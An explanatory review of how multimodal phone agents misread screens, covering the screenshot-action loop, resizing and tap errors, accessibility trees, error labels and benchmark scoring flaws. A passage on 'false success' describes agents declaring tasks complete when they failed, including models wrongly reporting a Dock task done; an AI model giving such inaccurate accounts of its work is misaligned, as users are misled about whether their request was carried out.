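# How multimodal models misread phone screens: missing interface knowledge and errors about changing screen states

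## How a model reads and operates a phone screen

A phone agent is software that operates a smartphone for its user. It looks at the screen, then taps, swipes and types until it has done what the user asked. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, interprets the screen and decides what to do. It describes each action in text, and ordinary software carries out the action on the phone.

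Before multimodal models, phone automation tools followed scripts that picked out each button by its internal identifier. *HyMobileAgent* (2026), the Hy Vision Team's report on its own phone agent, points out that such scripts fail whenever an app changes its appearance. A model that reads the screen can in principle operate an app it has never encountered. At the end of 2024, Anthropic released the first leading model that could operate a computer this way, according to *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and ByteDance has since put a similar phone assistant on a ZTE Nubia prototype.

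To operate a phone, such an agent must know what each control on the screen does. A control is anything a user can operate, such as a button, switch, slider or tab. The agent must also judge the screen state, which is what is currently true of the interface (for example, on or off, selected, disabled, blocked or loading), and notice when that state changes.

### The loop

A user with a shopping app open might tell a model to "turn off notifications for this app". Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, divides the work into four steps. First, the developer's software sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. Second, the model replies with a function call, which is structured text that names an action and its details. Third, the software performs the action. Fourth, the software captures a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which then chooses the next action.

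*Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (Schmid, 2026) gives working code for this loop. The model's reply looks like "click(y=300, x=500)", where the numbers are positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the phone. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the software converts them to a point 540 pixels across and 576 down. It then sends the tap through ADB, the standard tool for controlling an Android device from a computer.

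After each tap, the code returns the status "ok" to the model if the command was sent without an error, even if the tap landed on empty space or the wrong switch. Only the next screenshot shows what the tap did. Schmid's code takes that screenshot immediately, so it may capture the phone partway between two pages. Google's browser example waits up to five seconds for the page to load, then one more second, before taking the screenshot.

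Agents extend this loop in different ways. *HyMobileAgent* has 13 actions, including opening an app by name, waiting for a page to load, and handing the phone back to the user at a login or payment. Before each action, the model writes down the current state of the screen, its long-term plan, its next sub-goal, its next action and the result it expects. It can then compare the expected result with the next screenshot. If it repeats an action three times in a row, the software makes it stop and look for another route. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which a separate stage checks each proposed action before the phone receives it. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra, when operating browsers and desktops, write a short program that can combine several actions, so the model may make several clicks before it next sees the screen.

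### From screenshot to model input

The service that runs the model may first shrink the screenshot. It then divides the image into small squares called patches, and the model processes each patch as one unit, much as it processes a word or part of a word.

Anthropic's *Vision* gives Claude's patch size as 28 by 28 pixels. An image *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high therefore fills ⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ patches, where the brackets mean rounding up. A phone screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels fills 39 × 86, or 3,354, patches. Claude models from version 4.7 onward accept up to 4,784 patches and a long side of 2,576 pixels, so this screenshot keeps its full resolution. Older Claude models accept only up to 1,568 patches and a long side of 1,568 pixels. Under the resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the screenshot must shrink to 706 by 1,568 pixels for these models, about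 65 per cent of its original width and height. A symbol 30 pixels wide on the phone is then about 20 pixels wide, which is less than the width of one patch.

OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer choose how much detail to keep. At the "low" setting, GPT-6 Astra receives an image that fits within 512 by 512 pixels, which would leave this screenshot only 230 pixels wide. OpenAI advises using the "original" setting for operating computers and enlarging small text. It lists precise location among its models' limitations.

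Resizing can also make a tap miss. Claude gives positions in pixels of the shrunken image, and the developer's software has to convert them back. If the notification switch is 950 pixels across and 900 down on the phone, it is at about 621 and 588 in the smaller image. Software that skips the conversion taps 312 pixels too high, probably on a different row. Anyone who checks only where the tap landed will blame the model, even though it pointed at the right place. Positions on a relative grid, which Gemini and *HyMobileAgent* use, avoid this mistake because they do not depend on the size of the image.

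### What the screenshot leaves out

A screenshot shows a single instant, so a spinning loading symbol looks the same as a frozen one, and a message that appears and fades between two screenshots never reaches the model. Sending Claude an animation would not help, because Claude uses only the first frame.

The image also leaves out anything beyond the edge of the screen. The list of installed apps is usually too long to fit on the display, so the shopping app may be installed even though it isn't in the image. Schmid instructs the model to scroll down before it assumes an element is missing.

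Hidden state is any fact about the phone or app that the screen does not display. A closed menu does not show its contents, and a switch that has moved to "off" does not show whether the app's server has saved the change. Some tasks require the agent to act before the information it needs becomes visible, and *Learn from Move* (2026) lists several test sets built around that requirement.

Some designs also don't show the model earlier screens. *HyMobileAgent* gives its model only the current screenshot and the model's own notes on previous screens. This keeps the input short, but a wrong note, such as "notifications are already off", stays in the record after the screenshot that contradicts it is gone. Claude, by contrast, can still see images from earlier turns if the developer leaves them in the conversation.

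### The interface tree

Android can also describe a screen in text. The interface tree, which most researchers call the accessibility tree, is a structured list of on-screen elements and their properties. The operating system supplies it for screen readers and other assistive technology. According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, an entry can give an element's text, its position, and whether it is enabled, selected, scrollable or visible to the user. It can also give the state of a switch or checkbox as checked, unchecked or partially checked. On the notification page, the tree can therefore give a switch's setting directly, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the switch's colour and the position of its knob. On iPhones, XCUITest, Apple's testing framework, provides similar element trees. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test set that covers both systems, lets an agent work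 from the screenshot, the tree or both.

The tree's quality depends on how carefully the app was developed. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) calls the tree "an artefact of developer diligence". If a developer leaves a button without a description, the tree contains a button with no name. Android also lets custom-built elements define how they are reported. The tree may also include elements that are hidden or off screen, as Zhang and colleagues note. These extra elements help an agent that is looking for an app further down a list, but they could mislead one that is about to tap a control underneath a dialog.

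Screenshots preserve layout, icons and colour, but models often have trouble locating elements in them exactly. The accessibility tree gives exact positions, but its nesting may not match the visual arrangement, so an agent can lose track of which elements are next to each other. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) aims to fix this problem. Supplying both the screenshot and the tree takes more computation. A screenshot may also expose private messages to the company that runs the model, as does a tree that includes the text of those messages.

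Most phone agents work mainly from screenshots, and some also use the tree. *PriMobiBench* (2026) classes GUI-Owl-7B as screenshot-based and AutoGLM-Mobile as using both. *Coati* (2026) reads the tree first and uses the screenshot for games, drawing surfaces and embedded web pages that have no usable labels.

### Where one instruction can go wrong

To reach the shopping app's notification controls on a typical Android phone, the agent opens the system settings, the list of apps, the app's own entry and then its notification page. The shopping app's screen doesn't show this route, so the agent must already know it. Such interface knowledge is what a model knows before seeing the screen about what controls do, how to operate them and in what order tasks are done. A model without it might read every screen correctly but still search the app's account menu, find a switch for promotional emails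 and turn that off instead.

A model can plan badly even when it can identify the screens that lead to the right setting. Planning means choosing sub-goals, ordering them and deciding when to stop. For example, a model asked to stop a shop's notifications might silence the whole phone, which would also stop all other notifications.

The word "this" creates a separate problem. Once the agent leaves the shopping app for the settings, the screen no longer shows which app the user meant, so the agent must remember the name from an earlier screen. If it forgets, it could silence a different shopping app.

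The agent reaches the right page, where the switch is on. If the model takes the switch for off, it will conclude that there is nothing to do. This failure of perception is a misreading, which is a false belief about what the screen currently shows. In the reverse case, an agent that takes an "off" switch for "on" will tap it and turn the notifications back on.

The model may also read the switch correctly and decide to tap it, but give a position slightly too low, so the tap changes the sound setting on the next row. This is a failure of grounding, the step of finding the screen position of the element an instruction refers to.

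The model must read the screen again after the tap. A confirmation dialog may open, with the notification page still visible behind it. An agent that does not notice the dialog may press "back", which closes the dialog and leaves the notifications on. Google warns developers that unexpected pop-ups and layout changes can confuse the model.

The agent then reports that notifications are off. In Schmid's code, the loop ends when the model returns no more actions, and nothing else checks the result. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a run a "false success" when the agent declares a task complete but has failed it. Any of the errors above can cause a false success, as can a model that sees the right screen but reports it wrongly.

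### One error, several labels

To find out which ability failed, researchers usually review the trajectory (the full sequence of screens and actions in one attempt at a task) and label the failure, but they do not agree on the labels.

Misreading a switch can be classed as a failure of knowledge or of perception. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts telling whether a switch is on or off as interface knowledge, along with knowing what controls do and what a layout means. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) would call the same error "visual state misunderstanding", a failure of perception. Both classifications are defensible, because reading a switch requires both seeing where the knob sits and knowing that this position means "on", and a wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which was lacking.

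Papers also differ in how they classify errors that occur because the agent doesn't know where a setting is. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) has one category for missing knowledge and another for facts that the agent saw and later recalled or reported wrongly. Sun and colleagues sort errors into four broad groups (reasoning and planning, action, perception, and memory), none of them named for missing knowledge. Choi and colleagues have a label for actions that stay hidden until the user does something else, such as opening a menu.

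Some studies define grounding errors more strictly than others. Choi and colleagues count an error as grounding only when the model's written reasoning names the correct target but the tap misses it. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) uses the label more broadly, for any case where the plan was right but the agent could not locate or operate the correct element. Its scheme has no label for perception errors, so a misread screen has to be classed as planning, grounding or a mixture of the two.

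A tap that does nothing may be the hardest failure to classify. If the agent carries on as though the tap had moved the switch, its mistake fits two of Choi and colleagues' definitions. They count assuming that a failed action succeeded as a planning error, and wrongly inferring that a setting on the screen has changed as a perception error. They allow one failure to carry several labels, so their shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. *MemGUI-Agent* assigns each failed attempt a single main cause, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

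## How interface-reading errors are measured

Researchers test how well models read screens in four main ways. They ask questions about a control, compare a model's next action with one that a person recorded, let an agent attempt whole tasks on a running phone, or label what went wrong in failed attempts. These methods require different amounts of work from the model, so the same model can score 90 per cent on one test and 30 per cent on another.

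### Questions about one control

In the simplest test, a researcher draws a box around the notification switch on a screenshot and asks the model whether the switch is on. The model does not have to find the switch, plan a route to it or tap it, so a wrong answer cannot come from grounding or planning. Shi and colleagues use screenshot questions to test interface knowledge. *See, Think, Act* (2025) also requires the model to decide whether the switch needs a tap to reach the state the user wants.

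The box makes the test easier than real use because it shows the model which switch matters, and an agent halfway through a task has no such marker. Also asking which side the knob is on would help show whether a wrong answer came from a perception error or from missing knowledge.

### Comparing actions with a recording

In the second design, a person carries out a task while software saves every screenshot and action. The model later receives the instruction and one of the screenshots, and names the next action. Its answer counts as correct if it matches the recorded action. These tests are easy to run and repeat because they don't need a running phone. A wrong action can come from a misreading, missing knowledge or a bad plan, and the score alone doesn't show which. Scoring the type of action separately from its position does show when a model chose to tap but tapped the wrong place.

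In a test on recorded screens, the model sees the next recorded screen after each step, whatever it did. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mobile-Agent-v3* that errors therefore never accumulate. *GUI-CIDER* (2026), a study of how to train agent models, reports results on AndroidControl, a standard set of recorded Android tasks. Before any extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B got 52.5 per cent of single steps right but only 14.0 per cent of whole tasks.

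The recordings and scoring rules can also be wrong. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, corrected both in AndroidControl. The original scoring compared the model's tap with the exact point the person had tapped, so a tap at the other end of the same button could count as a miss. They instead accepted any tap inside the button's outline. They then looked for bad recordings among the tasks that three agents had all failed. A language model diagnosed each failure and proposed a correction, and human experts checked a large random sample of the proposals. In one case, the recorded action was a left swipe, although the search results the user wanted were already on the screen.

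On the harder half of the test, Qwen3-VL-235B's success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.7 per cent with the new tap scoring, then to 76.5 per cent with the corrected tasks. Across five models, the new scoring added 6.9 to 11.5 points and the corrected tasks added another 3.1 to 6.2. The models and screens stayed the same, and most of the apparent improvement came from the change in scoring.

New tap scoring should not affect whether a model chose to tap, type or swipe, yet Qwen3-VL-235B's action-type accuracy rose from 67.3 to 82.9 per cent at this stage, while its position accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Something else probably changed too, perhaps how the software interpreted the model's replies. The new scoring better explains the other four models' gains, since their position accuracy rose by 12 to 19 points and their action-type accuracy by about two points at most.

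The second stage is biased because Leung and colleagues reviewed only tasks that all three agents had failed, so the corrections could raise those agents' scores but never lower them. A wrong recording stayed in the test if any of the agents happened to match it. Leung and colleagues' own model, Magma-R1, gained the most at both stages, and they had trained it on samples selected from the corrected set. They also give conflicting figures for how much of AndroidControl is flawed, about 30 per cent in one place and over 70 per cent in another, so neither is safe to use as an error rate.

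### Several correct next actions

Even a flawless recording of a task shows only one way to complete it. An agent could reach the shopping app's notification page by opening the system settings or by pressing and holding the app's icon. If the recording uses the settings, a test that accepts only the recorded route would count pressing the icon as an error.

Im and colleagues built MobiBench, a test that can accept more than one valid action at each step. They took 508 tasks in 66 apps from existing collections and kept one recorded route for each. Two language models then suggested other actions that would make progress at each step. Human annotators added to the suggestions and removed bad ones, and three annotators decided the final list by majority vote. The average step had 2.95 valid actions. If the model being tested chooses any of them, the test continues along the recorded route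 as though the model had followed it.

To check the method, Im and colleagues scored one Android agent, running on GPT-4.1, in four ways on the same 105 tasks. The last column covers the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens.

| Scoring method | All tasks | Most crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| Recording, one valid action per step | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Recording, several valid actions per step (MobiBench) | 34.0% | 47.9% |
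| Live tasks, checked by a program | 30.6% | 14.6% |
| Live tasks, judged by people | 32.3% | 17.4% |

Accepting only one action per step halved the agent's apparent success. MobiBench's overall score is much closer to that of human evaluators, and Im and colleagues report 94.72 per cent agreement between the two. That figure comes from comparing the two averages, 34.0 and 32.3, not from counting the tasks on which the verdicts matched. On the crowded screens, MobiBench's score is almost three times the score from human evaluators, although 16 tasks is a small sample. Im and colleagues explain that people tend to record the shortest route, and the test returns the agent to that route after every step. MobiBench therefore cannot show whether an agent that misreads a screen and opens the wrong page would notice and go back.

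### Live tasks

In a live test, the agent operates a real or simulated phone, and a program checks the result, for example whether an app's notification setting is now off. AndroidWorld, a widely used live test, has 116 tasks, and Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code in its checks. Because the checks take so much code, test designers tend to use simple open-source apps, whose screens have fewer elements than those of popular commercial apps.

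Live tests are the closest to real use, but researchers can't tell from a success rate alone why an agent failed. They can learn more by replacing one part of the agent and keeping the rest. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this on tasks across phones, computers and the web. A better model for locating elements multiplied the success rate by 2.8 when the planning model stayed the same, while a better planner multiplied it by only 1.15 when the locating model stayed the same. In mid-2025, then, locating elements on the screen limited these agents more than planning did.

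Im and colleagues varied the input in the same way on their recorded tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 28.2 per cent of the tasks when it received the interface tree as a list, 32.7 per cent when it also received a screenshot with numbered marks on the elements, and 4.7 per cent when it received only the plain screenshot. Misreading can account for only part of that drop, because a model without the tree also has to work out every tap position itself.

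Where no program can check the result, a second model often judges it from the screenshots. Ye and colleagues use such judges to select training data. One compares the screens before and after each action, and another assesses the whole attempt, once from text alone and once with the images. If a judge misreads a switch as the agent did, it can approve a failed attempt. Human reviewers also disagree at times, and the three who reviewed attempts for MobiBench agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time.

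### Labelling failed attempts

Labelling is the most direct way to count the failures that involve a misreading. The best evidence is a sentence in the agent's reasoning, such as "notifications are already off", next to a screenshot that shows them on. Researchers label failures by hand or with a judge model. Choi and colleagues use a judge model, which can assign a label only when the record of the attempt contains visible evidence. This rule prevents speculation, but it will miss misreadings that the agent never put into words.

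Error analyses usually leave out successful attempts, including those in which the agent misread a switch and corrected itself one screen later. Without more data, the share of failures that involve misreading therefore cannot be used to calculate the share of screens that a model misreads, or the reverse.

### Guessing, wrong labels and small samples

A model that cannot see will still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The corrected score is the raw score minus the chance level, divided by 100 minus the chance level. On questions with four options, chance is 25 per cent, so a score of 60 per cent becomes (60 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 46.7 per cent. On yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50 per cent, the same score becomes 20 per cent.

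The chance level is not always obvious. If 80 per cent of the switches in a test are on, a model that always answers "on" scores 80 per cent, so a score of 90 per cent is only halfway between that baseline and a perfect score. Shi and colleagues allow "unknown" as a third answer to their yes-or-no questions, so the chance level depends on how often a guessing model would choose "unknown".

Wrong labels distort scores in another way. Suppose a model's true error rate on a two-way question is *e*, and a share *q* of the labels is wrong. The model appears to be wrong when it errs and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong:

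observed error = *e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)*q*

If a model's true error rate is 10 per cent and 9 per cent of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.09, or 17.2 per cent. Nearly half of these apparent errors are correct answers marked wrong because of a bad label, and even a perfect model would have a measured error rate of 9 per cent. This calculation assumes that the model and the labeller make mistakes independently. If a confusing switch design misleads both, they will agree on the wrong answer and the model will look better than it is.

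Small samples add uncertainty. If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its underlying accuracy runs from about 83 to 94 per cent. With 900 right out of 1,000, it narrows to about 88 to 92 per cent. Both calculations treat the questions as independent. A hundred questions about ten screens from one app contain less information than a hundred questions about a hundred apps, so the real uncertainty is often greater than these intervals show.

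### Taking the image away

The wording of a question often helps a model guess the answer without the image. For example, a model asked whether an app's notifications are on could answer "yes" because many apps turn them on by default. Chance correction doesn't account for this because it assumes that a model without the image would guess at random. Researchers check for this effect by rerunning the test without the image.

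*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares four versions of each multiple-choice question: complete, without the question text, without the image, and with only the answer options. If a model does well with the options alone, the wrong options are probably too easy to rule out.

How well models score without the image varies widely between tests. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49 to 60 per cent without the image and 57 to 94 per cent with it, so a weak model's score could be almost entirely guesswork. In *MIRAGE* (2026), accuracy without images was more than half of accuracy with them for every combination of model and test covered. By contrast, removing the image lowered scores by 34 to 61 points on the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), the text-only model Qwen3-8B scored 23.8 per cent on four-option questions,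 slightly below chance, but it is a small model and a stronger one might find clues that it missed.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran the check with a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Without the images and videos, it passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. Repeating the attempts helps to distinguish lucky guesses, which vary between attempts, from questions whose text reveals the answer. Pooling several models makes the two harder to distinguish. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1 per cent of questions. Five independent random guessers would reach 76 per cent on four-option questions, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level. The paper's finding that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten subject areas is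 more informative.

None of these tests uses phone screens, so they show how serious the problem can become but don't measure how serious it is for phone agents. Removing the image also fails to detect one kind of shortcut. A model might ignore the notification switch and rely on the text below it, "You won't receive alerts". To detect this, a researcher would need two screenshots that differ only in the switch.

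### MMBench-GUI and the tests near their ceiling

MMBench-GUI has four levels: understanding a screen, locating elements on it, completing tasks in one app, and completing tasks across several apps. The understanding level comes closest to a pure reading test. It has 3,582 multiple-choice questions about 1,194 screenshots from six platforms, including 307 from Android and 115 from iPhones and iPads. Each screenshot has an easy, a medium and a hard question, each with four to six options. The questions cover labels, layout, the state of the content and what the controls do, so an overall score doesn't separately measure how well a model reads switches.

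Claude 3.7 wrote the questions and answers, two OpenAI models checked and repaired them, and people then reviewed a sample. The checking models' instructions required each question to be answerable from the screenshot without outside knowledge. In principle, the level therefore tests reading more than interface knowledge.

| Model | Published | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | July 2025 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 35.7 |
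| GPT-4o | July 2025 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 53.5 |
| InternVL3-72B | July 2025 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 2025 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 94.2 |
| GUI-CIDER-8B | May 2026 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 91.8 |

The July 2025 scores from Wang and colleagues are not comparable with the later ones, although Ye and colleagues and *GUI-CIDER* both print them side by side. Wang and colleagues multiply each correct answer by (*m* − 1)/*m*, where *m* is the number of options, so a perfect model would score 75 per cent on four-option questions and at most 83.3 per cent on six-option ones. The rule doesn't remove the benefit of guessing, since a random guesser would still score about 19 per cent on four options. The printed formula can't be exactly what produced the table, because InternVL3-72B scored 83.6 on easy iOS questions, above the 83.3 maximum. The later papers seem to use plain accuracy, since GUI-Owl-32B's 89.29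 per cent on easy macOS questions matches 75 correct answers out of 84. If some version of the multiplier did lower the July scores, the best model may already have been near the maximum possible score.

Claude 3.7's result is also suspicious because it scored below 40 on questions it had generated. Wang and colleagues mention that their software had trouble extracting answers from some models' replies, so the low score may be partly due to the format of the answers.

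The best models now seem to score too close to the maximum on the understanding level to be distinguished. On Android alone, GUI-CIDER-8B scored between 88.2 and 93.4 per cent, depending on question difficulty. GUI-Owl-32B did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones, which suggests that its remaining errors have little to do with difficulty. Some may come from mistakes in the answer key, since people reviewed only a sample. GUI-CIDER-8B scored only 66.5 per cent on Shi and colleagues' test of interface knowledge, so a high score on the understanding level doesn't mean that a model knows how to use what it reads.

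Scores for locating elements are also rising. The best score on MMBench-GUI's second level was 74.3 per cent in July 2025, and a model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) had reached 92.0 per cent by July 2026. That model also scored 96.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-V2, an older test that covers phones, desktops and the web, but only 65.9 per cent on UI-Vision, which concentrates on desktop software.

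In a more demanding test, a model must list everything on the screen. *MUIAnno* (Parvez, Mufti and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 screens from 38 iPhone apps, on which people with design experience outlined and named 27,367 elements. Reviewers still had to correct about 14 per cent of the first labels. A model gets credit for an element if it names the right type and the area shared by its box and the human one is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. This is strict for small elements, because a box around a 30-pixel icon fails if it is more than 10 pixels off to one side.

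GPT-5.4 found 75 per cent of the elements, and 65 per cent of those it listed were correct. These two figures give an F1 score of 0.70. F1 is a kind of average that falls sharply if either figure is low. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.55. Models missed icons and status indicators more often than large buttons and blocks of text. These scores leave far more room for improvement than MMBench-GUI's, but they depend on drawing accurate boxes as well as on reading the screen. They also leave out screen state, so a model gets full credit for finding and labelling a switch even if it cannot tell whether the switch is on.

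## Missing knowledge of what controls do and how tasks are done

A model may find and name every control on a screen without knowing what the controls do. A bell icon in the shopping app could open a list of recent alerts or the alert settings, and the picture alone may not show which. Several research groups have tried to measure this knowledge separately from perception and grounding.

### The questions in GUI Knowledge Bench

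Shi and colleagues built GUI Knowledge Bench from more than 40,000 screenshots and 400 recorded attempts at tasks. Its 3,483 questions concern 292 applications on Android, iOS, Windows, macOS, Linux and the web. Interface questions ask what a control does, what state it is in or what the layout means. Interaction questions ask how to operate a control and what will happen next. Procedure questions ask in what order to do things and whether a task is finished. (Shi and colleagues reserve the name "interface knowledge" for the first group, while here the term covers all three.)

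For an interface question, the model gets one screenshot with the element marked and chooses from four answers, or from "yes", "no" and "unknown". Interaction questions come in three forms. In the first, the model gets a screenshot with an action marked and picks the screen that follows from four images. In the second, it gets the screens before and after an action and names the type of action. In the third, it is told the type of action and picks the details, such as which of several nearby points the user tapped. For procedure questions, the model either puts a list of steps in order or decides from the last few screenshots of an attempt whether the task is complete.

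People wrote the first interface questions and GPT-5 added more. Shi and colleagues then discarded any questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, could answer without the screenshot, and human annotators checked the rest.

Shi and colleagues tested twelve models from 2025. Xu, Zhang and colleagues later gave the same questions to their own model, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B (*Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, 2026). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

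| What the question asks | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of a control or screen | 83.0 | 74.8 | 49.5 | 77.1 |
| Function of a control | 84.1 | 81.5 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Meaning of the layout | 88.4 | 82.6 | 59.4 | 85.8 |
| Effect of an action | 74.8 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 70.7 |
| Type of action | 76.0 | 70.2 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| Details of an action | 45.8 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 64.1 |
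| Whether the task is complete | 69.5 | 70.3 | 38.7 | 73.4 |
| Order of the steps | 95.5 | 91.6 | 55.3 | 88.7 |
| Overall | 73.3 | 66.5 | 44.3 | 75.5 |

o3 almost always ordered the steps correctly and usually knew what a marked control did. It was much weaker on the details of actions. With four options, its 45.8 per cent comes to only 28 per cent after correction for guessing.

GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored highest overall, at 75.45 per cent before rounding, but did worse than o3 on five of the eight kinds of question. Its lead comes mostly from an 18-point advantage on questions about the details of actions.

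UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model specialised for operating screens, picked the correct next screen less often than random guessing would. Its developers built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 51.7 per cent on the same questions. Shi and colleagues suspect that training on whole tasks made UI-TARS worse at following the question format. If so, its low scores are weak evidence about its knowledge of interfaces.

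The questions on the order of steps may hardly test screen reading. GLM-4.5 got 91.9 per cent of them right but scored only 27.1 per cent on the effects of actions, close to the chance level of 25 per cent.

Models also score much higher when they can choose from answer options. When Shi and colleagues removed the options from the interface questions and had other models judge the replies, o3 fell from 85 per cent to 55–57 per cent, GPT-5 Chat from 85 to 52–55, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 79 to 47–49. Shi and colleagues find it reassuring that o3 still came first, but a phone agent doesn't get four options to choose from, so the lower scores may be closer to what it can recall unaided. But part of the drop may be artificial, because one of the sample questions asks which "of the following" statements is correct, and no model could answer that without the list.

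All these scores combine results from phones, computers and the web. Some of the mistakes, such as confusing a double click with a right click, could not happen on a phone. But models also chose a tap too often on the mobile questions, where the other possible actions were a long press, typing and scrolling.

### Gaps in knowledge that may be errors of perception

Shi and colleagues treat every wrong answer as a gap in knowledge. Their own examples suggest that the causes are more varied.

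In one question, a window headed "What's New in Safari" lies over a grid of icons, and the model must say whether it blocks them. It doesn't, but GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered that it did. Both had detected the window, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly identified it as modal, meaning that the user must close it before using anything behind it. A screenshot may not show whether a window is modal, so the model needed to know how Safari behaves.

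Another question shows an attempt to remove Freeform, a drawing app, from the Dock, the row of app icons on a Mac. The attempt removed a different app, but o3, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered that the task was complete and the Freeform icon was gone. The test counts this error as a gap in procedure knowledge, but it is a misreading, because the models applied the right criterion for completion and misidentified the missing icon.

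The questions on the details of actions probably depend even more on perception. For a typing action, the wrong options are the correct text with a typo, a changed capital or some missing letters. For a tap, they are nearby points. An experienced user could fail a typing question by overlooking one letter. This matters for the overall ranking because these are the questions on which GUI-Owl-1.5-32B overtook o3.

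Shi and colleagues also give an example from a live spreadsheet task. The agent correctly writes that dragging the small square at the corner of a cell will copy its formula down the column, but then starts the drag in the wrong place. This is a grounding error, because the agent named the right target and missed it, though Shi and colleagues attribute it to missing interaction knowledge.

Supplying the missing fact is a better way to test whether missing knowledge caused a failure. UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed all 32 attempts at each of several desktop tasks. In one, it had to add a note but kept inserting comments and text boxes because it did not know that the View button opens the notes pane. In another, it had to turn comma-separated text into a table. It saw that the program had selected "Tabs" as the separator but treated this as the right setting for commas. The model completed both tasks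 once the instruction spelled out what to do. Both failures therefore came from missing knowledge, but two chosen examples cannot show how common such failures are.

### Whether missing knowledge guarantees failure

Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model without the relevant knowledge is certain to fail. They turned 39 questions into small practical tasks. One question asked whether a page restricted its search results to Japan, and the switch for this was off. The matching task was to restrict the results to Japan, which takes one click. Five models attempted both versions, and whenever a model answered a question wrongly, it also failed the matching task.

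However, the models also failed most of the tasks whose questions they had answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 20 per cent of those tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 8.3 per cent and GPT-5 Chat completed 5.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-V-Pro completed none. A model that fails every task will fail the ones it knows least about, so these two models provide no evidence for the claim.

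The other three provide very little evidence. GPT-5 Chat completed 5.56 per cent, or one in 18, of the tasks whose questions it answered correctly. Since there were 39 questions, it must have either answered 36 correctly and completed two of those tasks, or answered 18 correctly and completed one. In the first case, it answered wrongly for only three tasks. A model that completes one task in 18 would fail all three 84 per cent of the time, even if knowing the answers made no difference. In the second case, it answered wrongly for 21 tasks, and the same model would fail all of them 30 per cent of the time.

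Shi and colleagues attribute the failures after correct answers to poor grounding, but the reply format may also have contributed. They asked every model for positions in pixels, whereas Gemini models normally use a relative grid. In *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a test with prompts tuned for performance, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 67.7 per cent of elements from a description of what they do, which is hard to reconcile with its completing none of 39 small tasks.

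Knowledge isn't strictly necessary, because an agent that doesn't know whether the Japan switch is on might still click it and succeed. The experiment supports the weaker point that answering a question about a control correctly is far from enough to be able to operate it.

### Giving the agent a plan

Knowledge of the right steps is easy to supply, because a plan can be added to the instruction. Shi and colleagues gave UI-TARS-1.5-7B written plans for the tasks in OSWorld, a live test on desktop computers. Without a plan, the model completed 24.8 per cent of the tasks. Plans by GPT-4o raised this to 27.6 per cent, plans by people to 28.2 per cent and plans by o3 to 30.8 per cent.

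The best plans added six points, and the agent still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks. If the agent's main weakness had been not knowing the steps, the human plans should have added more than 3.4 points. o3's plans helped more than the human ones, which is odd because the people presumably knew the software at least as well. Its plans may have been worded more explicitly, or the difference could be chance, since each figure is a single success rate with no margin of error.

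A plan also leaves out much of what an agent needs to know. It can include steps such as opening the notification page and turning off promotions, but the agent must still recognise the right control on that page. Shi and colleagues point out that this kind of knowledge is hard to write down in advance because nobody knows which controls the agent will encounter.

### Predicting what a control will do

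*AutoGUI-v2* focuses on elements that look alike but do different things. The model sees one highlighted element and picks the option that describes what will happen if the user clicks it, drags it or interacts with it in another way. Some wrong options describe what similar elements on the same screen do, and others describe unrelated functions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 70.3 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 66.9, GPT-5 at 66.5 and o3 at 65.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it also wrote the descriptions behind the questions, which people then checked. On GUI Knowledge Bench, o3 scored 84 per cent on the functions of controls. Models seem to know the usual meaning of an icon better than what it does in a particular place. They also did better on larger areas of the screen, such as a navigation bar, where GPT-5 scored 88.1 per cent.

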